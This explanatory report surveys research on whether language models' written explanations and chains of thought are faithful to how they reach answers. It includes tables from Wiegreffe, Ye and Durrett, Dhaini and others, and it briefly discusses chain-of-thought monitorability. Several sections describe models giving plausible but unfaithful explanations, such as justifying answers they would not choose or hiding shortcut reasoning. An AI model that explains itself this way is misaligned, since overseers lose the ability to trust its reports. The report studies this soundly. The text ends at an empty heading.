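# Chain-of-thought and few-shot explanations as a window on how language models reason

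## What a model's written explanation is and what it could show

A large language model is a program that continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It then chooses one, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer sequence. A chatbot produces everything it writes this way, including its explanations of its own answers.

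A free-text explanation is a reason for an answer, written in ordinary language by a person or a model. A reader can check the reason and may be able to use it to predict how the model will answer the next question. But this only works if the reason is related to the computation that produced the answer, and nothing in the process guarantees that it is. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing can produce a good reason for an answer it reached some other way.

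### Labels, prompts and two tasks

Much of the research uses classification tasks, where the model chooses from a fixed set of answers. The chosen answer is a label, and the answer that a dataset counts as correct is the gold label. For years the usual way to get a model to do such a task was fine-tuning, which means adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, on thousands of solved examples. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) showed in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, could often do such tasks without fine-tuning. They put solved examples, typically 10 to 100, into the input before the new case and let the model continue, leaving its weights unchanged. This kind of input is called a few-shot prompt. If every solved example in the prompt comes with an explanation, the most likely continuation of the new case has one too.

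Two tasks come up often. In one, natural language inference, the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built the Stanford collection, SNLI, with 570,152 such pairs. They showed paid online workers the caption of a photo, without the photo, and asked for one new caption that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, their instructions suggested "There are animals outdoors" as the true one and pets sitting on a couch as the false one. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers chose a label, and a label with at least three of the five votes became the gold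 label. All five agreed in 58% of these cases, so a gold label sometimes reflects only a narrow majority.

The other task is *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018), a set of 12,247 questions with five options each. Workers saw a concept such as "river" with three related concepts ("waterfall", "bridge", "valley"). For each related concept, they wrote a question that only it would answer, then added two more wrong options. One question asks where a frisbee in play is likely to be (outside, park, roof, tree or air). The gold label is "air". "Outside" is not really false, as is often the case with wrong options in this dataset, so a good explanation has to address the words "in play".

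### Explanations written by people

Before researchers prompted models for explanations, they collected explanations written by people for models to imitate. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) gave workers labeled sentence pairs from SNLI and asked them to highlight the words that mattered and explain why each label was right. In one pair, the premise describes an adult in black holding a stick, and the hypothesis describes an adult walking away empty-handed. The label is contradiction, and the worker explained, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." The researchers graded a sample of 1,000 explanations and found an error rate of nearly 10%, and twice that for entailment, where workers often gave only part of the reason or repeated the premise.

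Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, did the same for CommonsenseQA and called the result CoS-E. Its explanation of the frisbee question is "A frisbee floats on air." Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues (2021), in *Explanations for CommonsenseQA*, thought such explanations gave too little detail. Annotators for their dataset, ECQA, also had to say why each of the other options was wrong. Their frisbee explanation describes a disc designed to skim through the air, and adds that a frisbee can be in a park at any time but on a roof only after play. ECQA explanations average about 50 words, compared with 7 in CoS-E, and judges who compared the two on 100 questions preferred ECQA overall 92% of the time.

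All three groups showed their writers the right answer first, so the explanations they collected are justifications. Aggarwal and colleagues say openly that they set out to explain the gold label without regard to any model. A model that learns from such data learns how people defend a correct answer, but the data contain no information about how the model itself arrives at one.

### Before the answer or after it

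A model can write its explanation after the answer or before it. For a post-hoc explanation, the model first produces the answer from the question, then produces the explanation from the question and answer together. For a chain of thought, it first produces the explanation from the question, then produces the answer from the question and explanation together. Since each new token depends only on the tokens before it, the words of a post-hoc explanation cannot have influenced the answer. The words of a chain of thought could have, but they didn't necessarily, because the model still has access to the question when it answers and may rely on the question alone.

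Camburu and colleagues tried both orders in 2018, with much smaller networks. In their explain-first system, a second network chose the label from the explanation alone, without seeing the two sentences, which is stricter than anything in common use now. Accuracy was 84.0% for the answer-first system and 81.7% for the explain-first one. In a hand check of 100 test cases, the share of correct explanations rose from 35% to 64%. Part of that gain came from a better architecture, and the researchers had also picked the answer-first system for its labels and the explain-first one for its explanations. Rajani and colleagues gave the two orders names that still fit, "reasoning" for explaining first and "rationalization" for explaining afterwards.

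Few-shot prompting made the datasets less necessary. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021), Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues prompted GPT-3 with 8 to 24 solved examples to produce post-hoc explanations, and people often preferred these to those the crowdworkers had written. At about the same time, other researchers were having models write the steps before the answer. According to the survey *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Nye and colleagues had already used intermediate computations, which they called "scratchpads", mainly for work with computer programs.

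The version that became popular came from Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They added worked steps between each question and its answer in an ordinary few-shot prompt. In one test question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. With a standard prompt, the model answered 27. With worked steps in the prompt, it wrote that 23 minus 20 is 3 and that 3 plus 6 is 9, and answered 9. Eight such examples more than doubled the largest models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Models much below 100 billion weights wrote fluent but illogical steps and gained nothing. When Wei and colleagues put the steps after the answer instead, the gain disappeared, as one would expect if the steps help by being available when the model computes its answer.

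"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" says that a chain of thought also offers "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", since it suggests how the model might have reached an answer and where it went wrong. This is what people hope to get from written reasoning. The paper adds that a full account of the computations behind an answer remained an open question, and researchers have been working on it since.

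Until 2024, language models mostly wrote a chain of thought when a user asked for one. Developers then began training reasoning models to write one before every answer. The first prominent reasoning model was OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described it as a specialised extension of the chain-of-thought prompting trick. OpenAI (2024), in *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, said that o1 learned to correct its mistakes and drop approaches that were not working through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward.

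DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, published the training method for a comparable system. In the first version, R1-Zero, the model made 16 attempts at each question. A simple program rewarded an attempt if the final answer was correct and if the reasoning stood between the required markers. The training algorithm compared each reward with the group's average and made the better attempts more likely. Nobody gave the model reasoning to copy or graded the reasoning it wrote. The model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its chains of thought grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens.

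Such chains are now routine. Buteau's *AI traffic is becoming workflow traffic* summarises a usage study in which reasoning models went from a negligible share of tokens in early 2025 to more than half. The programmer Armin Ronacher wrote of these chains in August 2026, "They really are just text". The model writes its reasoning in the same way as its answer, and software sorts the two into separate streams. *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, by Nous Research, reports that most recent closed models withhold the raw reasoning and that users instead see a version transcribed by a smaller model.

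Training puts different pressures on a chain depending on the kind of model that writes it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that a chain prompted from an ordinary chat model has been under the same training pressure to look helpful and harmless as the model's other output. On their account, a reasoning model's chain gets no direct reward, and training changes it only to the extent that it helps the model reach a rewarded answer. This description fits R1-Zero well but fits the finished DeepSeek-R1 less well, because DeepSeek-AI added a reward for keeping the chain in one language and scored the reasoning as well as the answer for safety.

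### Plausibility, faithfulness and their neighbours

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished two qualities of explanations that earlier papers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its answer.

A model's explanation can give a good reason for its answer without giving the reason the model actually used. In an invented example, the premise is "A man is playing a guitar on a stage" and the hypothesis is "The man is sleeping". The model answers "contradiction" and explains that nobody can play a guitar on a stage while asleep. The explanation is true, relevant and convincing. But suppose the model had learned from its examples that hypotheses with the word "sleeping" are nearly always contradictions, and had based its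 answer on that word alone. Then it would also answer "contradiction" if the premise described the man snoring in a hammock with his eyes closed.

A real model could plausibly have this habit. Camburu and colleagues cite earlier work in which "sleeping" and "nobody" appeared mostly in contradictions, and in which a classifier that never saw the premise still got 67% of SNLI labels right. When they repeated the test with explanations, a network that saw only the hypothesis got 66 labels out of 100 right but only about 7 explanations. They concluded that shortcuts help much less with explaining than with labelling. That is true, but it doesn't rule out a shortcut in the guitar case, where the model can use the shortcut to choose the label and then read the premise to write the explanation.

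Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to rate explanations cannot settle whether they are faithful, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also want gold labels, the correct answers, kept out of the test. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer would expose a bad reason, and a rater who knew the right answer would mark it down for that. Even an explanation that helps people make better decisions may be unfaithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the highlighted words and would do better at their task, though the highlights contain no information about how the model works. The case that worries them most is a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, finds the explanation convincing and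 takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, rather than requiring perfection, and asking for which models, tasks and inputs an explanation is faithful enough to use. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it misleads. Their proposal seems right, but it makes it harder to judge whether an explanation is faithful enough, since a single counterexample no longer decides the question.

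Legibility, or how easily a person can read and follow the text, is another separate quality. R1-Zero's chains sometimes mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read, although the model solved problems well with them. DeepSeek-AI's language reward made the chains more readable but slightly reduced performance. Readability is not a reliable sign that a chain helped the model reach its answer.

The last of the four is simulatability, which is how well people can predict a model's outputs from its explanations. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, treat it as a special case of faithfulness in which a human does the predicting. A printout of the model's weights would be perfectly faithful, but a reader couldn't use it to predict the outputs. They are mainly interested in predictions on new questions. If a model's explanation is that eagles can fly because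 all birds can, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly, and can check this by asking. The choice of new question matters a great deal. In the guitar example, a reader who believed the explanation would correctly predict "contradiction" for a sleeping man who is supposed to be running a race, and only a case like the hammock would reveal the model's habit.

### Two meanings of "generality"

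Wiegreffe and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both measure the "generality" of explanations, and they mean different things by it.

Wiegreffe and colleagues showed raters an explanation without its question and asked how factual it was. Raters could call it generally true, partly true or generally false, or ask for more information. An explanation counted as general if the rater gave any of the first three answers. For example, "A frisbee floats on air" is general, but "He is holding one, so he must have it" is not, because nobody can tell who "he" is. This report calls this property rated generality. It concerns how a sentence is written, so a false sentence can have it.

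Chen and colleagues define an explanation's "simulation generality" by how varied the new questions are to which it implies the model's answers. They collect such questions, measure the similarity of each pair, and subtract the average similarity from one, so more varied questions give a higher score. "Humans do not consume meat" scores above "Muslims do not consume pork" because it bears on a wider range of questions. This score, too, does not depend on whether the explanation is true. A separate measure, simulation precision, assesses whether the model actually gives the implied answers.

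An explanation can have either property without the other. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" needs no context, but it lets a reader predict the answers to only a narrow set of questions, most of them about Canberra. A model asked whether a pear would sink in water might write, "No, and neither would anything else that light for its size." A rater who hasn't seen the question can't tell how light "that light" is, but a reader who has seen it can predict what the model should say about corks, table tennis balls and dry logs.

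## How a few worked examples make a model explain an answer

Wiegreffe and colleagues got GPT-3 to explain answers without training it on explanations. They used a version from the summer of 2021, a text predictor that OpenAI had not tuned to follow instructions. They therefore had to show it the task mostly through solved examples in the prompt.

### Building the prompt

Wiegreffe and colleagues drew 115 solved examples at random from the training data and wrote an explanation for each. For every new case, they sampled a fresh set from this pool. CommonsenseQA prompts had 8, 16 or 24 examples. SNLI prompts had 12, 18 or 24, always a multiple of three so that each label appeared equally often. GPT-3 accepted only about 2,000 tokens at a time, which limited prompts to 24 examples. The choice and order of examples can change a model's output considerably, but the researchers did not search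 for the best combination, so their results show roughly what an ordinary prompt of this type achieves.

They did try up to ten layouts. The best one for SNLI turned the task into a question with the answers "true", "false" and "neither", in place of entailment, contradiction and neutral. With invented sentences and only two solved examples, it looks like this:

```
Let's explain classification decisions.

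A woman is slicing bread at a kitchen counter.
question: A woman is holding a knife.
true, false, or neither? true
why? People slice bread with a knife, and she has to hold it to cut.

Two boys are waiting at a bus stop in the rain.
question: The boys are late for school.
true, false, or neither? neither
why? They could be going anywhere, at any time of day.

A man is shovelling snow off his driveway.
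question: The man is swimming in a lake.
true, false, or neither? false
why?
```

The prompt ends after the last "why?", and GPT-3 continues it. A sensible continuation here would be "He cannot shovel snow and swim at the same time." In one of the real prompts, the premise was that a dog was carrying an object in the snow, and the hypothesis was that it was asleep in its dog house. GPT-3 wrote, "A dog cannot carry something while asleep."

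In both cases the researchers had included the gold label, "false", in the prompt, so GPT-3 only had to supply a reason for it. They did this because raters in pilot studies found it hard to judge an explanation fairly when they disagreed with the answer being explained. Earlier studies had avoided the problem by rating only explanations of correct answers, which may have made the explanations look better than they were.

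This is a sensible control for a rating study, but it means the explanations justify answers the model may not have chosen. When Wiegreffe and colleagues removed the explanations from the prompt and let GPT-3 choose the label, it chose the gold label for only 50.8% of the CommonsenseQA questions and 46% of the SNLI pairs. So in about half the cases it had explained an answer it would not have given, and raters scored those explanations about as highly as the others. If a model can explain answers equally well whether or not it would choose them, its explanations are weak evidence of how it chooses.

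### The two orders as equations

Write x for the question, y for the answer and e for the explanation. There are two ways to split the probability that a model produces a particular answer and explanation together:

p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) · p(e | x, y)

p(y, e | x) = p(e | x) · p(y | x, e)

The vertical bar means "given". Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Are Training Resources Insufficient?*, used the first line as the training objective for systems that predict and then explain, and the second for systems that explain and then predict. The field still defines the two orders this way. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives the same two definitions and writes chain of thought in the same form as the second.

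Both equations hold for any two uncertain quantities, so we can't tell from them alone what causes what. They become informative when each factor is a step the model carries out. In the answer-first order, the model picks y from p(y | x), which does not include e, so the post-hoc explanation cannot affect the answer. In the explain-first order, it picks y from p(y | x, e), so the explanation can affect the answer, but it has no effect if this probability is the same whatever e is. The model may also lean towards an answer while it writes the explanation, in which case the choice is more or less made before the explanation is finished. Wiegreffe and colleagues' set-up uses only p(e | x, y), with the gold label as y, so the model never chooses an answer.

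*NILE* (2020) also criticizes both designs for lacking a natural way to test whether predictions are sensitive to the explanation. Such a test requires changing the explanation and checking whether the prediction changes.

Jang and Lukasiewicz came close to doing this by accident. They fine-tuned T5, a much smaller model than GPT-3, on CoS-E, which has five options per question. The answer-first system got 57.7% right and the explain-first system got 46.9%. The explain-first system had learned to choose answers from human explanations, but at test time it received explanations generated by another copy of T5. When they trained it on generated explanations instead, accuracy rose to 55.9%. The explanations evidently affected the answers, mostly for the worse.

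### Better examples and better formats

Wiegreffe and colleagues tested whether their own explanations would work better in a prompt than the crowdworkers'. They kept the same 115 examples and replaced only the explanations. GPT-3 then explained 250 test cases with each kind of prompt, and raters chose between the two explanations of each case.

| Source of the crowd explanations | Preferred result from the researchers' examples | Tie | Preferred result from the crowd's examples |
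|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 79.6% | 13.5% | 6.9% |
| ECQA | 74.7% | 9.5% | 15.9% |
| e-SNLI | 42.4% | 26.8% | 30.8% |

The gap is widest for CoS-E, which has many poor explanations. One question asks what a cat can do, given that it can't talk, and the crowdworker's reason for "meow" was "the cat is a small carnivorous mammal". The researchers instead wrote that a cat can meow as a way to vocalize. With CoS-E examples in its prompt, GPT-3 reproduced the crowdworkers' faults, including the misspelling in a recurring phrase from the dataset, "rivers flow trough valleys".

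The ECQA result may be somewhat inflated. ECQA's explanations rule out the other options, and GPT-3 would tend to imitate this, but the raters could not see those options.

The two conditions used the same model, question and label and differed only in the explanations of unrelated examples, so the output is hard to read as a direct report of why the model would choose the label. Good examples might still help a model put into words something it does compute, and a preference test cannot rule that out.

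The wording around the examples matters too. In *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) compared formats on four tasks: e-SNLI, ECQA, picking the more nonsensical of two sentences, and deciding whether a post is offensive. In every format the model wrote its answer, then "because", then the explanation. They also prompted models, but to compare formats they fine-tuned T5 and a related model, UnifiedQA, on 48 examples. Average accuracy was 54.1% with a format that had blanks for the answer and explanation, 59.6% with the layout of the most similar task from T5's earlier training, and 62.8% with each task phrased as a short question.

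The format doesn't account for all of this, because the question format was used with UnifiedQA, which had already been trained on many question-answering datasets, while the other two were used with T5. But the format could also have a large effect within a single model. On e-SNLI, UnifiedQA scored 40.7% with a "What is...?" question about two unmarked sentences, and 75.0% when the words "premise:" and "hypothesis:" preceded them.

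Marasović and colleagues also tested GPT-3 with 28 to 45 examples in the prompt. The largest UnifiedQA model they tried was more accurate than GPT-3 on three of the four tasks, yet raters found GPT-3's explanations more convincing on average. Choosing answers and explaining them seem to be at least partly separate abilities.

### Explanations that contradict the input or the answer

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, let the models choose their own answers. They compared prompts with no explanations, with explanations before the answers, and with explanations after the answers. They tested OPT, GPT-3, InstructGPT (a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions) and InstructGPT's successor, text-davinci-002.

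Each of the three tasks had 250 test questions. One was e-SNLI, and another was a hard version of HotpotQA, where the model has to combine facts from two paragraphs and ignore two misleading ones. The third was a synthetic task whose inputs are lists of statements, such as "Mary hangs out with Danielle" and "Danielle is a student", followed by a question such as who hangs out with a student. The correct explanation is always a pair of statements from the list, so a program can check it.

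| Model | Explanations in the prompt | Synthetic | HotpotQA | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | none | 40.5% | 49.7% | 44.0% |
| | before the answer | 29.6% | 52.6% | 39.3% |
| | after the answer | 40.2% | 43.3% | 43.4% |
| GPT-3 | none | 49.5% | 49.1% | 43.3% |
| | before the answer | 47.1% | 54.1% | 40.4% |
| | after the answer | 51.3% | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| InstructGPT | none | 54.8% | 53.2% | 56.8% |
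| | before the answer | 58.5% | 58.2% | 41.8% |
| | after the answer | 53.6% | 51.5% | 59.4% |
| text-davinci-002 | none | 72.0% | 77.7% | 69.1% |
| | before the answer | 86.9% | 82.4% | 75.6% |
| | after the answer | 81.1% | 77.2% | 69.4% |

These are averages over three to five sets of examples, and the variation between sets was often as large as the gain. For the first three models the benefit was small and unreliable, and explaining first lowered InstructGPT's score on e-SNLI by 15 points. Only text-davinci-002 gained on every task when it explained first. OpenAI had not published what made that model different, and Ye and Durrett were reluctant to draw conclusions from it. Earlier chain-of-thought studies had found large gains, and Ye and Durrett attributed the difference to the tasks, since theirs require reading while arithmetic resembles running a program.

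On the synthetic task in the table, text-davinci-002's accuracy rose from 72.0% to 81.1% with explanations *after* the answers. The model had not yet written an explanation when it answered, so the nine-point gain must come from the explanations in the solved examples. Explanations in a prompt can therefore make a model more accurate even when its own explanation contributes nothing.

Ye and Durrett then checked whether the explanations were nonfactual, meaning that they contradicted the input, or inconsistent, meaning that the model's answer did not follow from them. In one HotpotQA case, InstructGPT wrote that a manga series ran to 64 volumes, but according to the input it ran to 24, and the 64 belonged to a different series in the input. In another, it correctly wrote that George Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Andrew Johnson in 1808, but then answered that Atzerodt was older.

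How often each fault occurred depended on whether the model explained or answered first. When InstructGPT explained first on the synthetic task, 72.8% of its explanations were factual, but only 64.8% supported the answer that followed. When it answered first, 95.2% supported the answer, but only 51.6% were factual. Even text-davinci-002 got the facts wrong in about 17% of cases when it answered first.

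These faults helped identify wrong answers. On the synthetic task, when InstructGPT gave its answer before its explanation, 89.6% of its responses paired a right answer with a factual explanation or a wrong answer with a nonfactual one. Ye and Durrett went through the model's five most probable answers in order and rejected each one whose explanation included a statement that wasn't in the input, which raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%.

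If an explanation supports an answer and every statement in it is true, the answer is correct, so an explanation that supports a wrong answer must contain a false statement. Checking the explanation for false statements therefore tests the answer. The test depends little on how the model reasons, and it would work just as well if somebody else had written the explanation.

Ordinary text does not allow such an exact check, so for the other tasks Ye and Durrett measured word overlap. For HotpotQA, they scored each sentence of an explanation by the share of its tokens found in the best-matching paragraph, and gave the explanation the score of its worst sentence. They then trained a small formula to adjust the model's probabilities:

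p̂ = softmax(W[p; v] + b)

Here p is the model's original probabilities, v is the overlap score, and W and b are numbers learned from a few dozen extra labelled cases. The softmax function turns the results back into probabilities. On e-SNLI, with 128 labelled examples in all, accuracy reached 68.5%. The same method without the overlap score reached 65.4%, so using the explanations added about three points.

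### Explanations that help without justifying the label

In *FLamE*, Zhou, Zhang and Tan (2023) went further and had GPT-3 explain every possible label, including the wrong ones. Their illustration pairs a sentence about men playing frisbee in the woods with the claim that a group is playing, and gives one explanation each for "true", "maybe" and "false". The explanation for "false" is "Frisbee is not a type of game." A much smaller model, RoBERTa, then scored every label using the sentence pair and each explanation in turn. The label with the highest score overall was the answer. In most experiments, they fine-tuned GPT-3 on 16 examples per label instead of prompting it.

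The method reached 84.3% on e-SNLI, against 78.6% for the best system without explanations. GPT-3 on its own did worse when it had to explain, scoring 70.1% when it answered first and 50.6% when it explained first.

The explanations helped even though many were poor. In a sample of 20 test cases from e-SNLI, Zhou and colleagues found that only 45% of the explanations written for the correct label logically supported it, but 95% had the right sort of wording for their label. For instance, explanations of "neutral" tend to say that we do "not know" something, and explanations of entailment tend to contain "implies".

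To test whether the wording of the explanations was enough to help RoBERTa, Zhou and colleagues replaced nouns and some verbs at random, so that "The man is smiling, not frowning" might become "The sailor is creating, not working". RoBERTa's prediction changed in only 4.5% of e-SNLI cases. It never changed on e-HANS, a second dataset whose explanations follow fixed templates. RoBERTa was also given the original sentences, so its predictions may have been stable partly because it relied little on the explanations. Still, Zhou and colleagues reasonably conclude that label-specific wording accounted for much of the explanations' benefit.

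Human explanations also reveal the label. Jang and Lukasiewicz trained a model to predict e-SNLI labels from the human explanations alone, and it was right 97.9% of the time. This is hardly surprising, since the people who wrote the explanations knew the labels, but it means a classifier can predict the label from an explanation without following its argument.

### Whose explanations help

GPT-3 is long out of date, but *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, August 2026) tested newer models on six benchmarks. The models were GPT-4o-mini, two Llama models and Mistral-7B, all of them 2024 chat models rather than reasoning models. Each prompt had six solved examples, chosen from questions the model had got wrong without any examples. The explanations came from the model itself, from an outside model (GPT-4o-mini or o3-mini) or from people, for the two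 datasets that include human explanations.

To get the "self" explanations, Dhaini and colleagues gave the model the gold label for these questions, which it had answered wrongly, and had it write a new explanation. The model was therefore defending an answer it had not chosen, as it was with Wiegreffe and colleagues' prompts. The explanations it had originally written for its wrong answers were less useful on average.

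The table gives accuracy averaged over the four models. The last column is for a prompt with no examples, only an instruction to think step by step.

| Task | Examples without explanations | Self | Human | GPT-4o-mini | o3-mini | Step by step, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 79.1% | 75.3% | 77.3% | 79.9% | 78.0% | 75.6% |
| e-SNLI | 72.4% | 71.1% | 72.6% | 70.1% | 60.8% | 59.1% |
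| Spotting sarcasm | 58.7% | 55.6% | – | 80.1% | 81.4% | 75.2% |
| Boolean expressions | 67.1% | 87.7% | – | 90.0% | 91.6% | 80.6% |
| Causal judgement | 61.9% | 65.0% | – | 65.0% | 65.4% | 64.8% |
| GSM8K | 72.4% | 69.0% | – | 76.8% | 76.5% | 80.9% |

Dhaini and colleagues report that explanations often improved accuracy on the first five tasks, though nearly all of the improvement was in sarcasm and Boolean expressions. On ECQA and e-SNLI, the two tasks used in most of the earlier research, the best explanations added less than a point, and o3-mini's explanations lowered accuracy by almost 12 points on e-SNLI. A model's own explanations led to lower accuracy than no explanations on four of the six tasks. The prompts with explanations also included an instruction to write one, so the gains probably combine the effects of seeing explanations and writing one.

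The researchers also attached explanations to the wrong examples. Shuffling them within a dataset lowered accuracy by 3.8 to 10.2 points on average, depending on who had written them, and taking them from a different dataset lowered it by 7.5. This suggests that the content of explanations matters more than Zhou and colleagues' test implied. But accuracy did not collapse. On the sarcasm task, explanations about Boolean expressions lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, only about half of what GPT-4o-mini's proper explanations had added. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from slightly different selections of examples.

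In a last experiment, Dhaini and colleagues picked self-explanations by their scores on two automatic measures of faithfulness. One of these edits the explanation to favour another answer and checks whether the model switches to it. Choosing the most faithful explanations raised accuracy by about one point on average, and choosing the least faithful lowered it by about four. On the sarcasm task, though, the least faithful explanations by one measure raised accuracy by 10.9 points. The two measures disagreed on about half of all explanations. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable because one measure always labels only the top quarter as faithful. Even so, neither measure reliably predicts which explanations will help.

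### What better accuracy says about reasoning

Accuracy measures how often a model ends up with the right answer. For a model that explains first, this is an average over all the explanations it might write:

p(y | x) = Σₑ p(e | x) · p(y | x, e)

Suppose a model writes a sound explanation 80% of the time and a flawed one 20% of the time. It answers correctly after 95% of the sound explanations and 15% of the flawed ones, so its overall accuracy is 79%. A second model writes the same explanations but answers correctly 79% of the time whether the explanation is sound or flawed, because its answers don't depend on them. The two models have the same accuracy even though the explanations determine most of the first model's answers and none of the second's.

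A link between good explanations and right answers is weak evidence that the explanations influenced the answers, because an easy question can produce both. Ye and Durrett found the closest match between the two when the model answered before explaining, so the explanation could not have influenced the answer.

When adding explanations to a prompt improves accuracy, something about them has changed what the model computes. For arithmetic, where the gain disappears if the steps come after the answer, the model is probably using the steps it has written. For the reading tasks, the solved examples or a few telltale words could account for much of the gain. Researchers can test whether the model uses its own explanation by keeping the question and prompt fixed, changing only that explanation, and checking whether the answer changes.

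## How people judge whether an explanation supports an answer

To judge whether an explanation justifies an answer, a reader decides whether the explanation is true and whether it gives a reason for the answer. This takes a crowdworker about a minute and requires no knowledge of the model that wrote the explanation. These ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness, but they can still show what a model's explanations are like and where they fail.

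Wiegreffe and colleagues collected unusually detailed ratings of explanations for 250 test cases from CommonsenseQA and 250 from SNLI. GPT-3 explained the gold label of each case, and three crowdworkers judged each explanation. Crowdworkers also judged the human-written explanations that CoS-E, ECQA and e-SNLI provide for the same cases.

### Six questions and seven scores

Judges first saw the explanation alone and said how factual it was and whether it was grammatical. The factuality question provided the scores for both factuality and rated generality. Judges could not change either answer after submitting it.

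Then the question and the gold label appeared, and judges decided:

- whether the explanation added any facts, information or reasoning
- whether the new information was relevant to justifying the answer
- whether the amount of information was too little, enough or too much
- whether the explanation was acceptable overall (in a separate round of the study)

Wiegreffe and colleagues noticed that earlier questionnaires tended to combine the first three of these in a single rating of "informativeness", which made it hard to see what was wrong with a bad explanation. They included the question about new information because some explanations in their trials only repeated the question with the answer filled in. For example, when a CommonsenseQA question asked what a person's bladder is immediately after peeing, GPT-3 explained the answer "empty" with "After peeing, the bladder is empty." This explanation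 is true, grammatical and clear without context, but it doesn't explain anything.

They deliberately left "relevant" undefined, but the instructions included a worked example. The question was where a lantern is likely to be if it is not for sale, and the answer was a house. The sample explanation was that people keep furniture, such as lanterns, at home for personal use. According to the instructions, this statement is "generally true" and adds the relevant fact that lanterns are furniture, so the standard for factuality was not very strict.

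The table gives the mean scores. A yes counts as 1 and a no as −1, so a mean of 0.5 corresponds to about 75% yes answers. Factuality runs from −1 (false) to 1 (true). For the amount of information, −1 means too little, 0 means enough and 1 means too much.

| Explanations | Generality | Factuality | Grammar | New information | Support for the label | Amount | Acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
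| GPT-3 on CommonsenseQA | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| CoS-E | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| ECQA | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| GPT-3 on SNLI | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| e-SNLI | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

GPT-3 did best on the qualities that judges assessed before they saw the question. Its explanations were nearly always grammatical, and judges could usually assess their truth without context. ECQA and e-SNLI, the two better collections of human-written explanations, scored higher than GPT-3 on support for the label.

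### What the support scores leave out

GPT-3's support scores in the table, 0.5 on CommonsenseQA and −0.1 on SNLI, come from different sets of judgements. Judges always answered the question about support on SNLI, but on CommonsenseQA they answered it only if they had found new information. The gap therefore doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-3 is much better at supporting answers on CommonsenseQA.

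GPT-3's new-information score of 0.1 on CommonsenseQA means that judges found something new in its explanations about 55% of the time. They called the new information relevant in about 75% of those cases, so the explanation added something relevant in about 41% of all judgements. The same calculation gives 68% for ECQA and 19% for CoS-E. These figures are rough because they come from rounded averages.

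SNLI needs no such correction, and its score of −0.1 means that about 45% of all judgements were favourable. So the large gap between the tasks may come entirely from the rule for skipping the question. The 41% is a minimum, though, because some judges who found nothing new might have said that the explanation supported the answer if they had been able to. It is also unclear how SNLI judges who found no new information were supposed to answer the question about its relevance.

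### Preferences against human-written explanations

In a separate test, judges saw a question and its gold label and chose the better of two explanations, one written by GPT-3 and the other taken from a human-written dataset. Wiegreffe and colleagues ran the comparison twice, first with the dataset's explanations in GPT-3's prompt and then with explanations they had written themselves.

| Dataset | Explanations in GPT-3's prompt | Human-written preferred | Tie | GPT-3 preferred |
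|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | the dataset's | 20.3% | 34.9% | 44.8% |
| | the researchers' | 7.2% | 13.9% | 78.9% |
| ECQA | the dataset's | 52.7% | 12.9% | 34.4% |
| | the researchers' | 44.5% | 9.7% | 45.7% |
| e-SNLI | the dataset's | 63.6% | 11.6% | 24.8% |
| | the researchers' | 49.6% | 9.7% | 40.7% |

With the better prompts, GPT-3's explanations matched those in ECQA and came fairly close to those in e-SNLI. This was surprising in 2021, when the standard approach was to train a model on thousands of human explanations. GPT-3 also beat CoS-E, but that was less impressive because CoS-E's explanations are much weaker.

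A preference does not show that the preferred explanation is good. When judges rated explanations individually, they accepted about 85% of those from e-SNLI and only about half of GPT-3's, yet they preferred GPT-3's in 41% of the direct comparisons. If both explanations are poor or both are fine, the choice may depend on small differences in wording.

### What makes an explanation acceptable

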